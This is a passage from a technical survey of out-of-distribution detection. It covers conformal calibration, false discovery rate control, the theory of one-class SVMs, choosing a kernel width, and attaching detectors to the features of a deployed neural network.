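Tong and colleagues use the same binomial sum in their "umbrella algorithm" for Neyman–Pearson classification, which turns any scoring method into a classifier with a capped type I error. They train on half of the normal points, plus abnormal ones if available, and take the threshold from the ordered scores of the other half. Even the lowest calibration score is too high a threshold unless (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, which requires at least 59 calibration points for a 5% cap with 95% confidence. Their paper also gives two other minimums but swaps them. The correct values are 29 points for a 10% cap with 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% cap with 90% confidence. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025)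 apply the algorithm to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays, with default α and δ of 10%.

The exact calculation is worth doing because it gives a tighter bound than Vovk's simpler one, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to α. With 1,000 calibration points, α = 5% and 95% confidence, the Beta distribution gives a bound of 6.2%, compared with 8.9% from Hoeffding's inequality. When data contain ties, the Beta distribution is no longer exact, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that it still gives an upper bound on the error.

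If a detector trained on all of 2,000 normal points has 100 support vectors, counting them shows that its type I error is at most 6.8% with 95% confidence. Splitting the same points into training and held-out halves lowers the bound to 6.2% with k = 50 and to 5% with k = 39. The gain is modest here but grows when the boundary adapts closely to the data. With 400 support vectors, counting gives a type I error between 15.7% and 24.7% at the trained threshold, while the held-out bounds don't change.

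### Rare kinds of normal input

A 5% type I error is an average over all normal inputs, so a detector can reject some kinds of normal input more often than others. If one road photograph in ten thousand shows fog, a detector can reject every foggy one and add only 0.01 percentage points to its type I error. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. Both groups may object to calling its error rate 5%.

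Computing p-values within categories fixes this, because a foggy photograph is then compared only with other foggy photographs. Each category has its own guarantee, but it also needs its own calibration points. If one normal photograph in ten thousand is foggy, collecting 59 foggy ones takes about 590,000 normal photographs. Vovk also proves that, when inputs are continuous, no prediction method can guarantee the error rate separately for every individual input and still be useful.

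### When the detector tests many inputs

Operators often care less about the share of normal inputs rejected than about the share of alerts that are mistaken. The expected share of alerts that are mistaken is called the false discovery rate (FDR). In the earlier example, where 100 of the 100,000 daily inputs were OOD, a type I error of 5% meant that more than 98% of alerts were mistaken.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a target level q for a batch of M inputs. It finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jq/M, and flags the j inputs with the smallest p-values. If there is no such j, it flags nothing.

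Conformal p-values complicate this because every input in the batch shares one calibration set. If the calibration scores are high, all the p-values come out low. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove that the procedure tolerates this kind of positive dependence, so the FDR stays at or below q on average over calibration sets. Other methods are less robust to it. Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values of a batch to decide whether it contains any outliers, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set.

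The smallest possible p-value also becomes a serious constraint. With M = 100,000, q = 10% and 1,000 calibration points, the procedure can flag nothing unless at least 1,000 inputs score below the entire calibration set. About 100 normal inputs will do so by chance, and there are only 100 OOD inputs, so on a typical day the detector raises no alerts. Flagging as few as 100 inputs requires at least 9,999 calibration points.

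#### p-values that hold for one calibration set

The Beta calculation gives a guarantee for one particular calibration set, but only at a single α chosen in advance. It therefore does not cover the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, whose cut-off depends on the p-values. To address this, Bates and colleagues construct *calibration-conditional* p-values, which are valid at every cut-off at once with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

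The method again starts from m uniform draws, sorted in increasing order, and sets limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₘ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every draw is below its own limit. An ordinary p-value of i/(m + 1) is replaced by bᵢ. In one version, with m = 1,000 and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. Because the p-values are larger, the detector flags fewer inputs, including OOD ones.

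Bates and colleagues tested both kinds of p-value with a one-class SVM as the scorer. They simulated 100 practitioners, each with 1,000 normal points for training and 1,000 for calibration. Each point had 50 features. Every practitioner was given 100 test sets of 1,000 inputs, a tenth of them outliers with a larger random spread. At a target of 10%, ordinary p-values controlled the FDR on average, but the FDR exceeded the target for too many individual practitioners. Calibration-conditional p-values kept it below 10% for at least 90% of practitioners, consistent with the theory.

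They also ran the one-class SVM on seven real data sets, again with a tenth of the test inputs abnormal. The table gives averages at a target FDR of 20%, using a refined version of the procedure that estimates how many test inputs are normal.

| Data set | FDR, ordinary p-values | Outliers caught | FDR, calibration-conditional | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.8% | 100% | 14.8% | 100% |
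| Handwritten digits | 17.5% | 22.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Mammography | 18.8% | 17.1% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| ALOI (object images) | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Cover, Credit card, KDDCup99 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average FDR is below the target in every row, but on three data sets the one-class SVM achieves this by flagging nothing. Other detectors did find outliers in these data sets. With ordinary p-values, an isolation forest, a detector built from random decision trees, caught 67.9% of the outliers in the credit card data and 75.4% in KDDCup99. A nearest-neighbour method caught 98.7% in Cover. Bates and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings throughout, including ν = 0.5, so a tuned one-class SVM might have done better.

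The stronger guarantee eliminates few correct detections when the scores separate normal from out-of-distribution inputs well, as on Shuttle. When the separation is poor, it can eliminate most of them, and on the handwritten digits it eliminated more than nine-tenths.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Conformal calibration is now available in a Python package, which Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) present in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. The package wraps detectors from scikit-learn and other libraries, including ones the user has already trained. In their demonstration on the Shuttle data, an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration points and a target FDR of 20% had an actual FDR of 18% and caught 99% of the outliers. They warn that some popular detectors do not have a fixed scoring function after training, which makes their p-values invalid. A one-class SVM avoids this problem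 because its scoring function is fixed once it is trained.

The widest recent test, in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), uses features taken from neural networks. It covers 96 combinations of network, normal data and OOD data, drawn from images, text and scanned documents. With α at 10%, the conformal detector's type I error averaged 6.0% and reached 11.4% in the worst case. A single result above 10% does not contradict the theory, since the guarantee is for the average. The guarantee assumes that the calibration data still match the normal inputs, so it fails when those inputs drift.

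Several papers try to detect more outliers at the same FDR. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) use the fact that outliers often cluster, for example at certain hours in network traffic. Their method divides each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem common. The ordinary guarantee doesn't hold for weighted p-values, so they pair every test input with a held-out normal point that receives the same weight. If the test input is normal, both members of the pair are equally likely to have the lower weighted p-value. The number of pairs in which the held-out point has a very low weighted p-value therefore estimates how many of the flagged inputs are normal. The method needs one additional normal example for every input tested, or 100,000 a day in the earlier example.

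FDR control still limits only the expected share of alerts that are mistaken, so the share in a given batch can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share in a batch.

### What calibration costs

*Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) lists three drawbacks of splitting the normal data into training and calibration sets: the detector learns from fewer points, the p-values are coarser, and a different random split can flag different inputs. In the table of thresholds, going from 200 to 1,000 calibration points raises the average type I error that a user can allow, under a 5% cap with 95% confidence, from 2.5% to 3.9%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only another 0.7 percentage points. For a single detector with a 5% cap, about 1,000 calibration points are therefore usually enough, and the remaining data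 is better used for training.

Users with little data can reuse it through cross-validation, which Hennhöfer and colleagues' package offers. This trains several detectors, each without one part of the data, and scores every point with a detector that was not trained on it. The guarantee is weaker than the exact one for a single split. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that trains the one-class detector on the normal data and the test inputs together. Calibration points and test inputs then influence the score in the same way, so exchangeability holds without a split. But the user has to retrain for every new batch, and training a one-class SVM took nearly eight minutes on the protein data described earlier.

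Some common practices void the guarantee. Retraining on all the data after setting the threshold changes the score, so the threshold no longer applies. Choosing the kernel width by looking at the calibration scores also voids the guarantee, because the score then depends on the calibration data. A user who tries ten widths this way can restore 95% confidence by requiring 99.5% for each, which lowers k from 39 to 33 with 1,000 calibration points. Choosing the width using only the training split avoids this reduction.

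Abnormal points that slip into the calibration set can instead make the detector miss more OOD inputs than it needs to. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 calibration points are really OOD and have the lowest scores. The 50th smallest score is then only the 30th smallest among the 980 normal points, so the cap still holds and the average type I error drops from 5.0% to 3.1%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) is about this problem.

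Calibration does not improve the score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee holds for any score, even random noise, but that how useful the result is depends mainly on the score. A detector with random scores and α = 5% would reject about 5% of normal inputs and about 5% of OOD ones. Another example is the one-class SVM with a far too narrow kernel, which rejects every new normal input at its own threshold. Calibration points and new inputs all score close to zero, and if rounding makes these scores equal, every new input has a p-value of 1. The calibrated detector then accepts everything, with a type I error of 0%.

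#### Strict control of the other error

Some users would rather limit the OOD inputs that get through. Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, built a classifier for this purpose. It uses the representations inside a trained neural network to measure how far each new image is from the nearest validation images of each class, and it refuses to classify the image unless one class is significantly closer than the others. Refusal is thus the null hypothesis, and a "type I error" in their paper means accepting an OOD input, the reverse of Bates and colleagues' usage.

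Dziedzic and colleagues found that applying all their safeguards at once was too strict. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that the network classified with about 99% accuracy, a stringent variant could reject 10% of normal digits. They therefore loosened the tests, giving more weight to the deeper layers of the network. The version they compared with other methods rejected 4.4% of normal digits, but it accepted 18.2% of letter images and 17.0% of clothing images. At the same rejection rate, thresholding the network's confidence accepted 20.0% of the letters but only 6.8% of the clothing.

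A user could treat the smallest p-value from p-DkNN as an ordinary score and set its cut-off on held-out digits. This would cap the rejection rate for normal digits at any chosen level, but the cut-off would no longer limit how many OOD images the classifier accepts.

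## What do the bounds leave unsaid about catching abnormal inputs?

A guarantee on the type I error is worth little by itself, since even a detector that assigns random scores can have one. Such a detector's type I and type II error rates add up to 100%, so if it wrongly rejects 5% of normal inputs, it misses 95% of abnormal ones.

A trained detector can do even worse. If normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a detector that rejects only the inputs within 0.063 of zero has a type I error of 5%. Its type II error is 99.3% on abnormal inputs from a bell curve with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Neither margin bounds, support-vector counts nor calibration would rule out this detector, because none of them involves the OOD distribution.

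### No detector works against every OOD distribution

For any detector that accepts some inputs, there is an OOD distribution that produces only those inputs, and the type II error is then 100%. A guarantee of low type II error must therefore exclude some OOD distributions. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) call the unrestricted problem ill-posed for this reason and replace it with finding the support of the normal data, roughly the region where normal inputs can occur. An input outside the support is certainly OOD, but a detector that accepts the whole support misses every OOD input inside it.

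Overlap between normal and OOD inputs is one obstacle to catching abnormal inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning requires a single detector that brings two errors, rejecting normal inputs and accepting OOD ones, each close to the lowest level it could reach separately. Overlap usually makes this impossible, because accepting an input that could be either normal or OOD risks one error and rejecting it risks the other. The paper proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, so the difficulty isn't caused by having to choose a threshold.

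A detector can fail to separate normal from abnormal inputs even when the two never overlap. Suppose a company issues 50 million of the 100 million possible eight-digit codes, chosen at random, and a detector trains on 1,000 of them. The training codes give no information about which other codes are valid. If the detector rejects a share q of unseen codes, its type I error is about q and its type II error is about 1 − q, which is no better than rejecting codes at random.

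Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a general version of this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If a share π of inputs is OOD, no training method can guarantee an overall error rate below π(1 − π) for every pair of non-overlapping normal and OOD distributions, no matter how much normal data it uses.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions under which both errors can be made as small as desired. In the table, a "fixed sample size" is one that achieves a given accuracy for every distribution that meets the assumption. When there is no fixed sample size, the amount of data needed depends on the unknown distribution.

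| Assumption | Detector that works | Is there a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of more than τ separates normal from OOD inputs | Accept everything within τ of a training point | Yes, if the normal data have a known maximum extent |
| No overlap, and the density of either the normal or the OOD inputs changes only gradually | Accept small balls around the training points, or areas where the estimated density is high | Yes, under the same condition |
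| No overlap, and the normal inputs have a density and a convex support | Accept the convex hull of the training points | No, with two or more features |

The gap assumption gives the simplest guarantee, because under it the detector never accepts an OOD input. The type II error is therefore 0%, and only the type I error depends on the amount of data. We can bound the type I error by dividing the region that may contain normal inputs into N cells, each at most τ across. The detector accepts an entire cell once it contains a training point. A cell with probability p is still empty after n training points with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average type I error. That contribution is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average type I error is at most N/(en).

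For a cube with sides of length 1 and a gap of 0.5, two features require 9 cells, and 67 training points bring the bound below 5%. With ten features, the same calculation gives 7¹⁰ cells, or about 282 million, and 2.1 billion training points. Real data may occupy only a small fraction of the cells and need far fewer points, but the user can rely on this only if they know it is true of their data.

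Fang and colleagues also consider a finite list of possible normal distributions. They find that OOD detection is then learnable if and only if, for each normal distribution, one detector is close to optimal against all the OOD distributions that may accompany it. They conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

### The smallest region that holds the normal data

Researchers often assume that OOD inputs are equally likely everywhere in some bounded space. The type II error is then the share of that space that the detector accepts. The best detector with a type I error of 5% therefore accepts the smallest-volume region that holds 95% of normal inputs, called a minimum-volume set.

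Such a region is normally also a density level set, the set of all inputs where the density p(x) of normal data is at least some level μ. If the region included a low-density patch and left out a high-density one, swapping patches of equal probability would reduce its volume.

For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the minimum-volume set containing 95% of normal inputs runs from −1.96 to 1.96. If OOD inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, this set misses 20% of them, while a one-sided rule that accepts everything below 1.645 has the same type I error but misses 58%. The one-sided rule does better if the OOD inputs follow the same bell curve shifted to mean 2, missing 36% compared with 48% for the minimum-volume set. If the OOD inputs instead cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum-volume set misses practically all of them. A detector that rejects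 only inputs within 0.063 of zero would miss 53%, also with a type I error of 5%.

The meaning of "evenly" also depends on the scale. Suppose the logarithm of a sensor reading follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The minimum-volume set for 95% contains readings from 0.14 to 7.1 on the logarithmic scale, but readings from 0.03 to 5.2 on the original scale. A reading of 6 is therefore normal on the logarithmic scale and abnormal on the original one, even though the data and the type I error are the same.

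Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, point out that level-set methods can perform arbitrarily badly when OOD inputs are not evenly spread. Their remedy is to collect unlabelled inputs from deployment, of which an unknown share π is OOD. If p₁ is the density of OOD inputs and p_X that of the unlabelled mixture, then

p_X(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π p₁(x)/p(x)

The left-hand side rises whenever p₁(x)/p(x) does, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector for telling the mixture from normal data is also the best for telling OOD inputs from normal data. A user can therefore train a classifier to separate the normal samples from the unlabelled ones without knowing p₁ or π.

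But a small π magnifies mistakes. With the type I error held at its cap, any shortfall in separating the two samples can grow by a factor of 1/π. In the earlier example with 100 OOD inputs among 100,000, a shortfall of 0.01 percentage points could add 10 points to the type II error. If π is zero, the classifier has nothing to learn and may be useless. Scott and Blanchard therefore suggest mixing a few evenly spread artificial points into the unlabelled sample, so that the method falls back on level sets when there are no real OOD inputs.

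### Does a one-class SVM find a level set?

The ν-property concerns only the share of points rejected. Vert and Vert note that it left open whether the accepted region approaches a minimum-volume set, and they answer this question with a theorem for a Gaussian kernel whose width shrinks as the training set grows.

They rescale the score so that the threshold is 1 and write the training problem as

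minimise (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − f(xᵢ))₊ + λ‖f‖²

where f is the rescaled score and λ is the strength of regularisation, which plays the role of ν. They also scale the kernel so that its total volume is 1. Then n goes to infinity and the width σ goes to zero, while λ stays fixed. The width must shrink more slowly than n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features, so that the number of training points within one width of a typical input keeps growing. The collapse under a narrow kernel occurs when this condition fails.

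Two things happen in the limit. The average over training points becomes an average over the normal distribution, and the penalty ‖f‖² becomes the ordinary integral of f(x)². The problem is then to minimise

∫ [p(x)(1 − f(x))₊ + λf(x)²] dx

Each input x now contributes separately, so the best value of f can be found one input at a time. For f below 1, setting the derivative to zero gives f(x) = p(x)/(2λ). Raising f above 1 only adds to the penalty. The solution is therefore

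f(x) = min(p(x)/(2λ), 1)

Vert and Vert prove that the trained score approaches the density of normal data, capped at 2λ. The integral of the squared difference between the two goes to zero in probability.

A user can therefore recover the level set for any μ below 2λ by accepting inputs with a score of at least μ/(2λ). The accepted region recovers the level set in the sense that its excess mass, which is its probability minus μ times its volume, approaches the largest possible value. The true level set attains that value.

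The theorem does not cover the SVM's own boundary, where the rescaled score is 1. In the limit, every input with a density above 2λ has that score, so small fluctuations determine which of them the detector accepts. The user has to lower the threshold below 1 to get a level set of the density.

This affects the choice of ν. Because ν is the average weight of a training point as a share of the cap, it tends to ∫ min(p(x), 2λ) dx in this limit. For the bell curve, the density at the boundary of the 95% region is 0.058. But with ν = 5%, the score levels off once the density reaches about 0.008, so it cannot be used to locate that boundary. The cut-off level 2λ exceeds 0.058 only if ν is above about 28%. This is consistent with Thomas and colleagues' practice of fixing ν at 0.4 and then moving the threshold, and with their poor experience with ν = 5%.

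Convergence may be very slow. For reasonably regular densities, Vert and Vert's bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(4+3d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data with two features and about 131,000 times as much with ten. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink faster.

With a fixed kernel width there is no such guarantee, even with unlimited data. Suppose half the normal inputs form a narrow cluster at 0 with standard deviation 0.1, and half form a broad one at 10 with standard deviation 1. The kernel width is 1 and ν is 1, so the score is the average similarity to the training data. The score is 0.44 at 0.5, which is five standard deviations from the centre of the narrow cluster, but only 0.35 at the centre of the broad cluster, where normal inputs are about 27,000 times as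 dense. Any threshold that accepts the most typical member of the broad cluster therefore also accepts an input that almost never occurs in normal data. More data would only make the estimates of these scores more precise.

### Classifying against artificial background points

Level sets can also be learned with an ordinary two-class classifier. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, treat the normal data as one class and draw the other from a background distribution that the user chooses. If V is the share of background points that the detector accepts, its weighted error is

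R = (type I error + cV)/(1 + c)

where c sets the relative cost of accepting background points. The detector that minimises R accepts exactly those inputs where normal data are more than c times as dense as the background. Driving R to its minimum is equivalent to recovering this region. With an evenly spread background, this is an ordinary density level set.

R can be estimated from held-out normal data and freshly drawn background points, so detectors can be compared without real outliers. The choice of background is also explicit, whereas a density estimate implicitly assumes a background spread evenly in whatever units the data use.

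Steinwart and colleagues trained a two-class SVM in this way and compared it with a one-class SVM. Both used Gaussian kernels, with settings chosen to minimise R on validation data.

| | Synthetic data | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 12 |
| Normal points for training | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Background points for training the two-class SVM | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Normal points for testing | 100,000 | 5,664 |
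| Background points for testing | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Range of c | 0.01 to 100 | 0.005 to 50 |

On the synthetic data, the one-class SVM had a clearly higher R at small values of c, where the detector rejects few normal inputs. The difference was larger when the normal data formed two clusters instead of one. On the traffic data, which came from one computer over 16 months with each point summarising an hour, the two-class SVM had a much lower R at nearly all values of c. A mixture of bell curves did about as well, so the advantage is not specific to the two-class SVM.

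The comparison somewhat favours the two-class SVM, because it trains on the same kind of background points that define R. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledged that this may penalise the one-class SVM but knew of no fairer approach.

The two-class SVM also has stronger theoretical support. With a suitable kernel and regularisation that weakens at the right rate, it recovers the level set for any c. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel prove in *Density Level Detection is Classification* that the excess in R can shrink faster than 1/√n if the density crosses the chosen level sharply enough, whereas Vert and Vert's rate for the one-class SVM is always slower than 1/√n.

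Even so, R does not measure performance on real anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a detector can come very close to the minimum R and still detect actual intrusions poorly if the background does not resemble them.

### Choosing the kernel width without outliers

The same idea gives a way to choose the kernel width. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, fit a ball around the training data in the original input space and fill it evenly with artificial outliers. They then choose the width and ν for SVDD together, by minimising

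½ × (share of training points that are support vectors) + ½ × (share of artificial outliers accepted)

The first term estimates the type I error, as in the leave-one-out argument, and rises when the kernel is too narrow. The second term measures the volume of the accepted region and rises when the kernel is too wide. On handwritten threes with about 30 features, this gave a detector that used 11% of the training examples as support vectors and rejected 12% of new threes.

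Tax and Duin also tested the method on images made of two textures, training on 400 small patches of one texture and using the other as real outliers. The table shows the results for one image when they kept different numbers of features. For the last row, they replaced the ball with a box.

| Features | Artificial outliers drawn from | Artificial outliers accepted | Normal patches rejected | Real outliers accepted |
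|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ball | 0.0% | 4.9% | 41.9% |
| 35 | Ball | 1.4% | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| 12 | Ball | 5.0% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| 12 | Box | 0.0% | 1.6% | 50.7% |

The 160 features could separate the textures much better than this. With settings chosen by hand, the detector rejected 16.7% of normal patches and accepted only 3.5% of the real outliers. The automatic method missed such settings because almost no artificial outliers fell near the normal data.

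If the accepted region is a ball and the artificial outliers fill a ball with a 10% larger radius, the share of outliers that land in the accepted region is 1.1^(−d), where d is the number of features. This is 39% with 10 features but about 0.00002% with 160, so even 100,000 artificial outliers would probably all miss the region. The second term is then zero for every reasonable width, and nothing stops the method from choosing a very wide kernel. Drawing the outliers from a box makes this worse because most of a box's volume is in its corners. In 12 dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills only 0.03% of it.

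Steinwart and colleagues' later method chooses the width and ν by minimising R on held-out normal data and background points. It measures the type I error directly instead of counting support vectors, and the user can set the relative weight c. But it has the same difficulty in high dimensions, because background points are rarely near the normal data.

Another of Tax and Duin's images shows that a good volume estimate is not enough to catch outliers. The chosen detector rejected 8.3% of normal patches and accepted 9.9% of artificial outliers, but it accepted 98.9% of the real outliers. The normal texture consisted of straws, and the real outliers came from a texture of shorter pieces of similar straw. The outlier patches formed a tight cluster inside the normal region, so no choice of kernel width based on volume could have revealed the failure.

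### What a large margin implies

A large margin does limit which OOD inputs the detector can accept. The score is a weighted average of similarities to the training points, so an accepted input must have a similarity of at least ρ to one of them. With a Gaussian kernel, the detector therefore rejects every input that is farther than

σ√(2 ln(1/ρ))

from all the training points. Without slack, ρ is the square of the margin. A margin of 0.2 gives a distance of 2.5 kernel widths, and a margin of 0.9 gives 0.65. If real OOD inputs are always farther from the training data than this, the type II error is 0%. This is the gap assumption again, and the margin cannot show whether it holds.

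Raising the margin by widening the kernel can even increase the type II error. Suppose the normal data form two tight clusters six units apart. With a kernel width of 1, the margin is 0.71 and the detector rejects an input halfway between the clusters. Widening the kernel to 10 raises the margin to 0.96, but the detector now accepts that input and everything else on the line between the clusters. For OOD inputs near the midpoint, the type II error rises from 0% to 100%.

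Even for a fixed kernel, the largest margin gives the smallest cap in feature space, but this cap need not correspond to the smallest region in the original space. Suk and Kpotufe tracked the type I error and the margin in simulations of a one-class SVM and their own variant. On data from two unchanging clusters, the two methods produced similar margins and boundaries. But Suk and Kpotufe had to plot the regions to compare how tightly they fit, which is practical with two features but not with hundreds.

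## How is a one-class SVM attached to a deployed model, and how well does it detect?

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of features before it chooses a label. A one-class SVM that monitors the classifier usually works on those features, so it requires no change to the network and does not affect its accuracy. The usual arrangement has five steps:

1. Run normal examples through the deployed network and record the output of one chosen layer.
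2. Reduce and scale this output. A convolutional layer, for example, produces a grid of values for each of its channels, and averaging each grid leaves one number per channel.
3. Train a single one-class SVM on the resulting vectors, or one for each of the classifier's classes.
4. Set the threshold on held-out normal inputs.
5. Score every new input. If the detector rejects it, withhold the network's prediction and pass the case to a person or a fallback system.

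The response to a detection depends on the application. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a driving monitor intended to trigger a switch to another controller or to a human. *Quality assurance of organs-at-risk delineation in radiotherapy* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for detecting poor organ outlines, so that doctors have fewer to review.

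### Why raw inputs work poorly

A Gaussian kernel on raw images compares them pixel by pixel. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel, so the kernel treats the original and shifted pictures as completely different. Pictures of two different animals on the same green lawn, however, may count as similar.

In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) trained a one-class SVM on the pixels of one class of images, after compressing them to their main directions of variation, and treated the other nine classes as abnormal. The AUROC averaged 91.3% on the MNIST digits but only 64.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The detector did best there with trucks as the normal class, at 75.9%, probably because most truck pictures have a street below and sky above. With birds it scored 50.0%, the same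 as guessing. These figures are all slightly inflated because Ruff and colleagues chose the kernel width using a tenth of the test images.

Learned features also helped in *NetVAD* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection. Replacing raw traffic statistics with features from a large pretrained model raised the one-class SVM's macro F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alerts, from 45.8% to 61.2% on one data set and from 0.18% to 33.9% on another. An isolation forest still did substantially better. The SVM's training set was limited to 25,000 normal examples because the computation required grows quadratically with the number of examples.

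A one-class SVM applied to a network's features still needs a suitable kernel width. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes one used to detect poisoned rules in a language model's knowledge base. It is trained on 60 legitimate rules, each represented by 768 standardised features, with γ set to 0.1. If standardising gives every feature a variance of 1, the squared distance between two different rules averages about 1,560, so their similarity is about e⁻¹⁵⁶. Almost every rule is then similar only to itself, and the detector will reject nearly any new rule, legitimate or poisoned. scikit-learn's default γ would be about 77 times smaller. ν limits only the rejection rate on the training data, although the paper describes it as directly controlling the maximum false positive rate.

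### Which layer?

The last layers of a classifier produce features that separate its classes, and these features may omit whatever distinguishes normal images from OOD ones. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues therefore trained a one-class SVM on each layer's output and kept the layer that best separated normal images from a sample of OOD ones. For a VGG-16 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this was the second convolutional layer.

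The table shows the type II error at a type I error of 5%. The OOD images show everyday objects (TinyImageNet), indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) and house numbers (SVHN).

| OOD images | Highest class probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 35.5% | 33.0% | 31.8% | 25.6% |
| LSUN | 27.4% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| SVHN | 28.4% | 23.7% | 29.6% | 8.5% |

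ODIN also uses the highest class probability but first rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters the image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. The one-class SVM missed the fewest images in every row, even though Abdelzad and colleagues had tuned ODIN on some of the OOD images.

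A later test found a much smaller advantage. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, noticed that earlier studies had often shrunk the OOD images by linear interpolation, which left visible artefacts that made the images easy to detect. They retested Abdelzad and colleagues' detector on images shrunk with a better method. The figures below are AUROCs for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

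| OOD images | Class probability, 2019 | One-class SVM, 2019 | Class probability, 2022 | One-class SVM, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 87.6% | 95.9% | 85.7% | 87.1% |
| LSUN | 90.2% | 98.2% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| SVHN | 89.1% | 97.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% |

The advantage over the simplest baseline fell from about eight percentage points to less than two. Resizing cannot fully explain the drop, because the house-number images are already the right size. Wang and colleagues also used a different OOD set to choose the layer, and trained their own network.

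Their results for individual layers show how risky that choice is. On a mixture of five OOD sets, the AUROC was 60% at the first of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, 90% at the third, 66% at the ninth and 92% at the last. House numbers were easiest to detect at the fifth layer and LSUN scenes at the last. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the AUROC at the twelfth layer was 38%, which means the detector usually scored OOD images as more normal than normal ones.

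Wang and colleagues train a one-class SVM on each layer and use the most abnormal result, so they don't have to choose a layer. With CIFAR-100 and VGG-16, this gave an average AUROC of 86.0% over the five OOD sets, compared with 72.8% for the highest class probability. Most of the gain came from visually simple images. The AUROC for texture images rose from 75.8% to 93.3%, but for LSUN scenes it fell slightly, from 73.0% to 72.5%.

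### When the network has already seen the training data

Abdelzad and colleagues trained the detector on the same images that trained the network. This is convenient, but the features of those images may cluster more tightly around their class than the features of new normal images, because a network fits its training images more closely than new ones. In their experiments, VGG-16 correctly classified only 70% of new CIFAR-100 images, while such networks often classify nearly all their training images correctly.

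Even a small difference in spread can greatly increase the type I error when there are many features. Suppose the features are independent and follow bell curves, and their standard deviation is 10% larger for new normal images than for training images. A detector accepts every image within a set distance of the mean, chosen so that it rejects 5% of the training images. It then rejects 7.5% of new normal images with one feature, 27% with 50 features, and 92% with 512. Real features are correlated, which makes the increase smaller, but the type I error still rises.

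This also invalidates the margin and support-vector bounds. Both assume that the detector's training points come from the same distribution as new normal inputs, but here the features are distributed differently even if the images are not. Training the detector on fresh normal images restores the assumption. If these are scarce, the user can train on the reused images and use fresh ones only to set the threshold, which is enough for the held-out guarantee. Cai and Koutsoukos did this for their driving monitor, reusing 8,160 images for training and collecting 2,040 new ones for calibration.

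### One detector or one per class?

A single detector has to enclose every class. If ten classes form tight, well-separated clusters in feature space, its margin is only about 0.32. Separate detectors can each use a kernel width that suits their class, and they are faster to train. If training time grows with the square of the number of points, ten detectors, each trained on a tenth of the data, together take a tenth of the time a single detector would.

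Other kinds of detector also treat each class separately. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) fits a nearest-neighbour detector to each class of a medical classifier of DNA data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) divides each class into clusters and puts a box around each cluster.

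The overall type I error depends on how the user combines the detectors. Suppose each one rejects 5% of new normal inputs from its own class.

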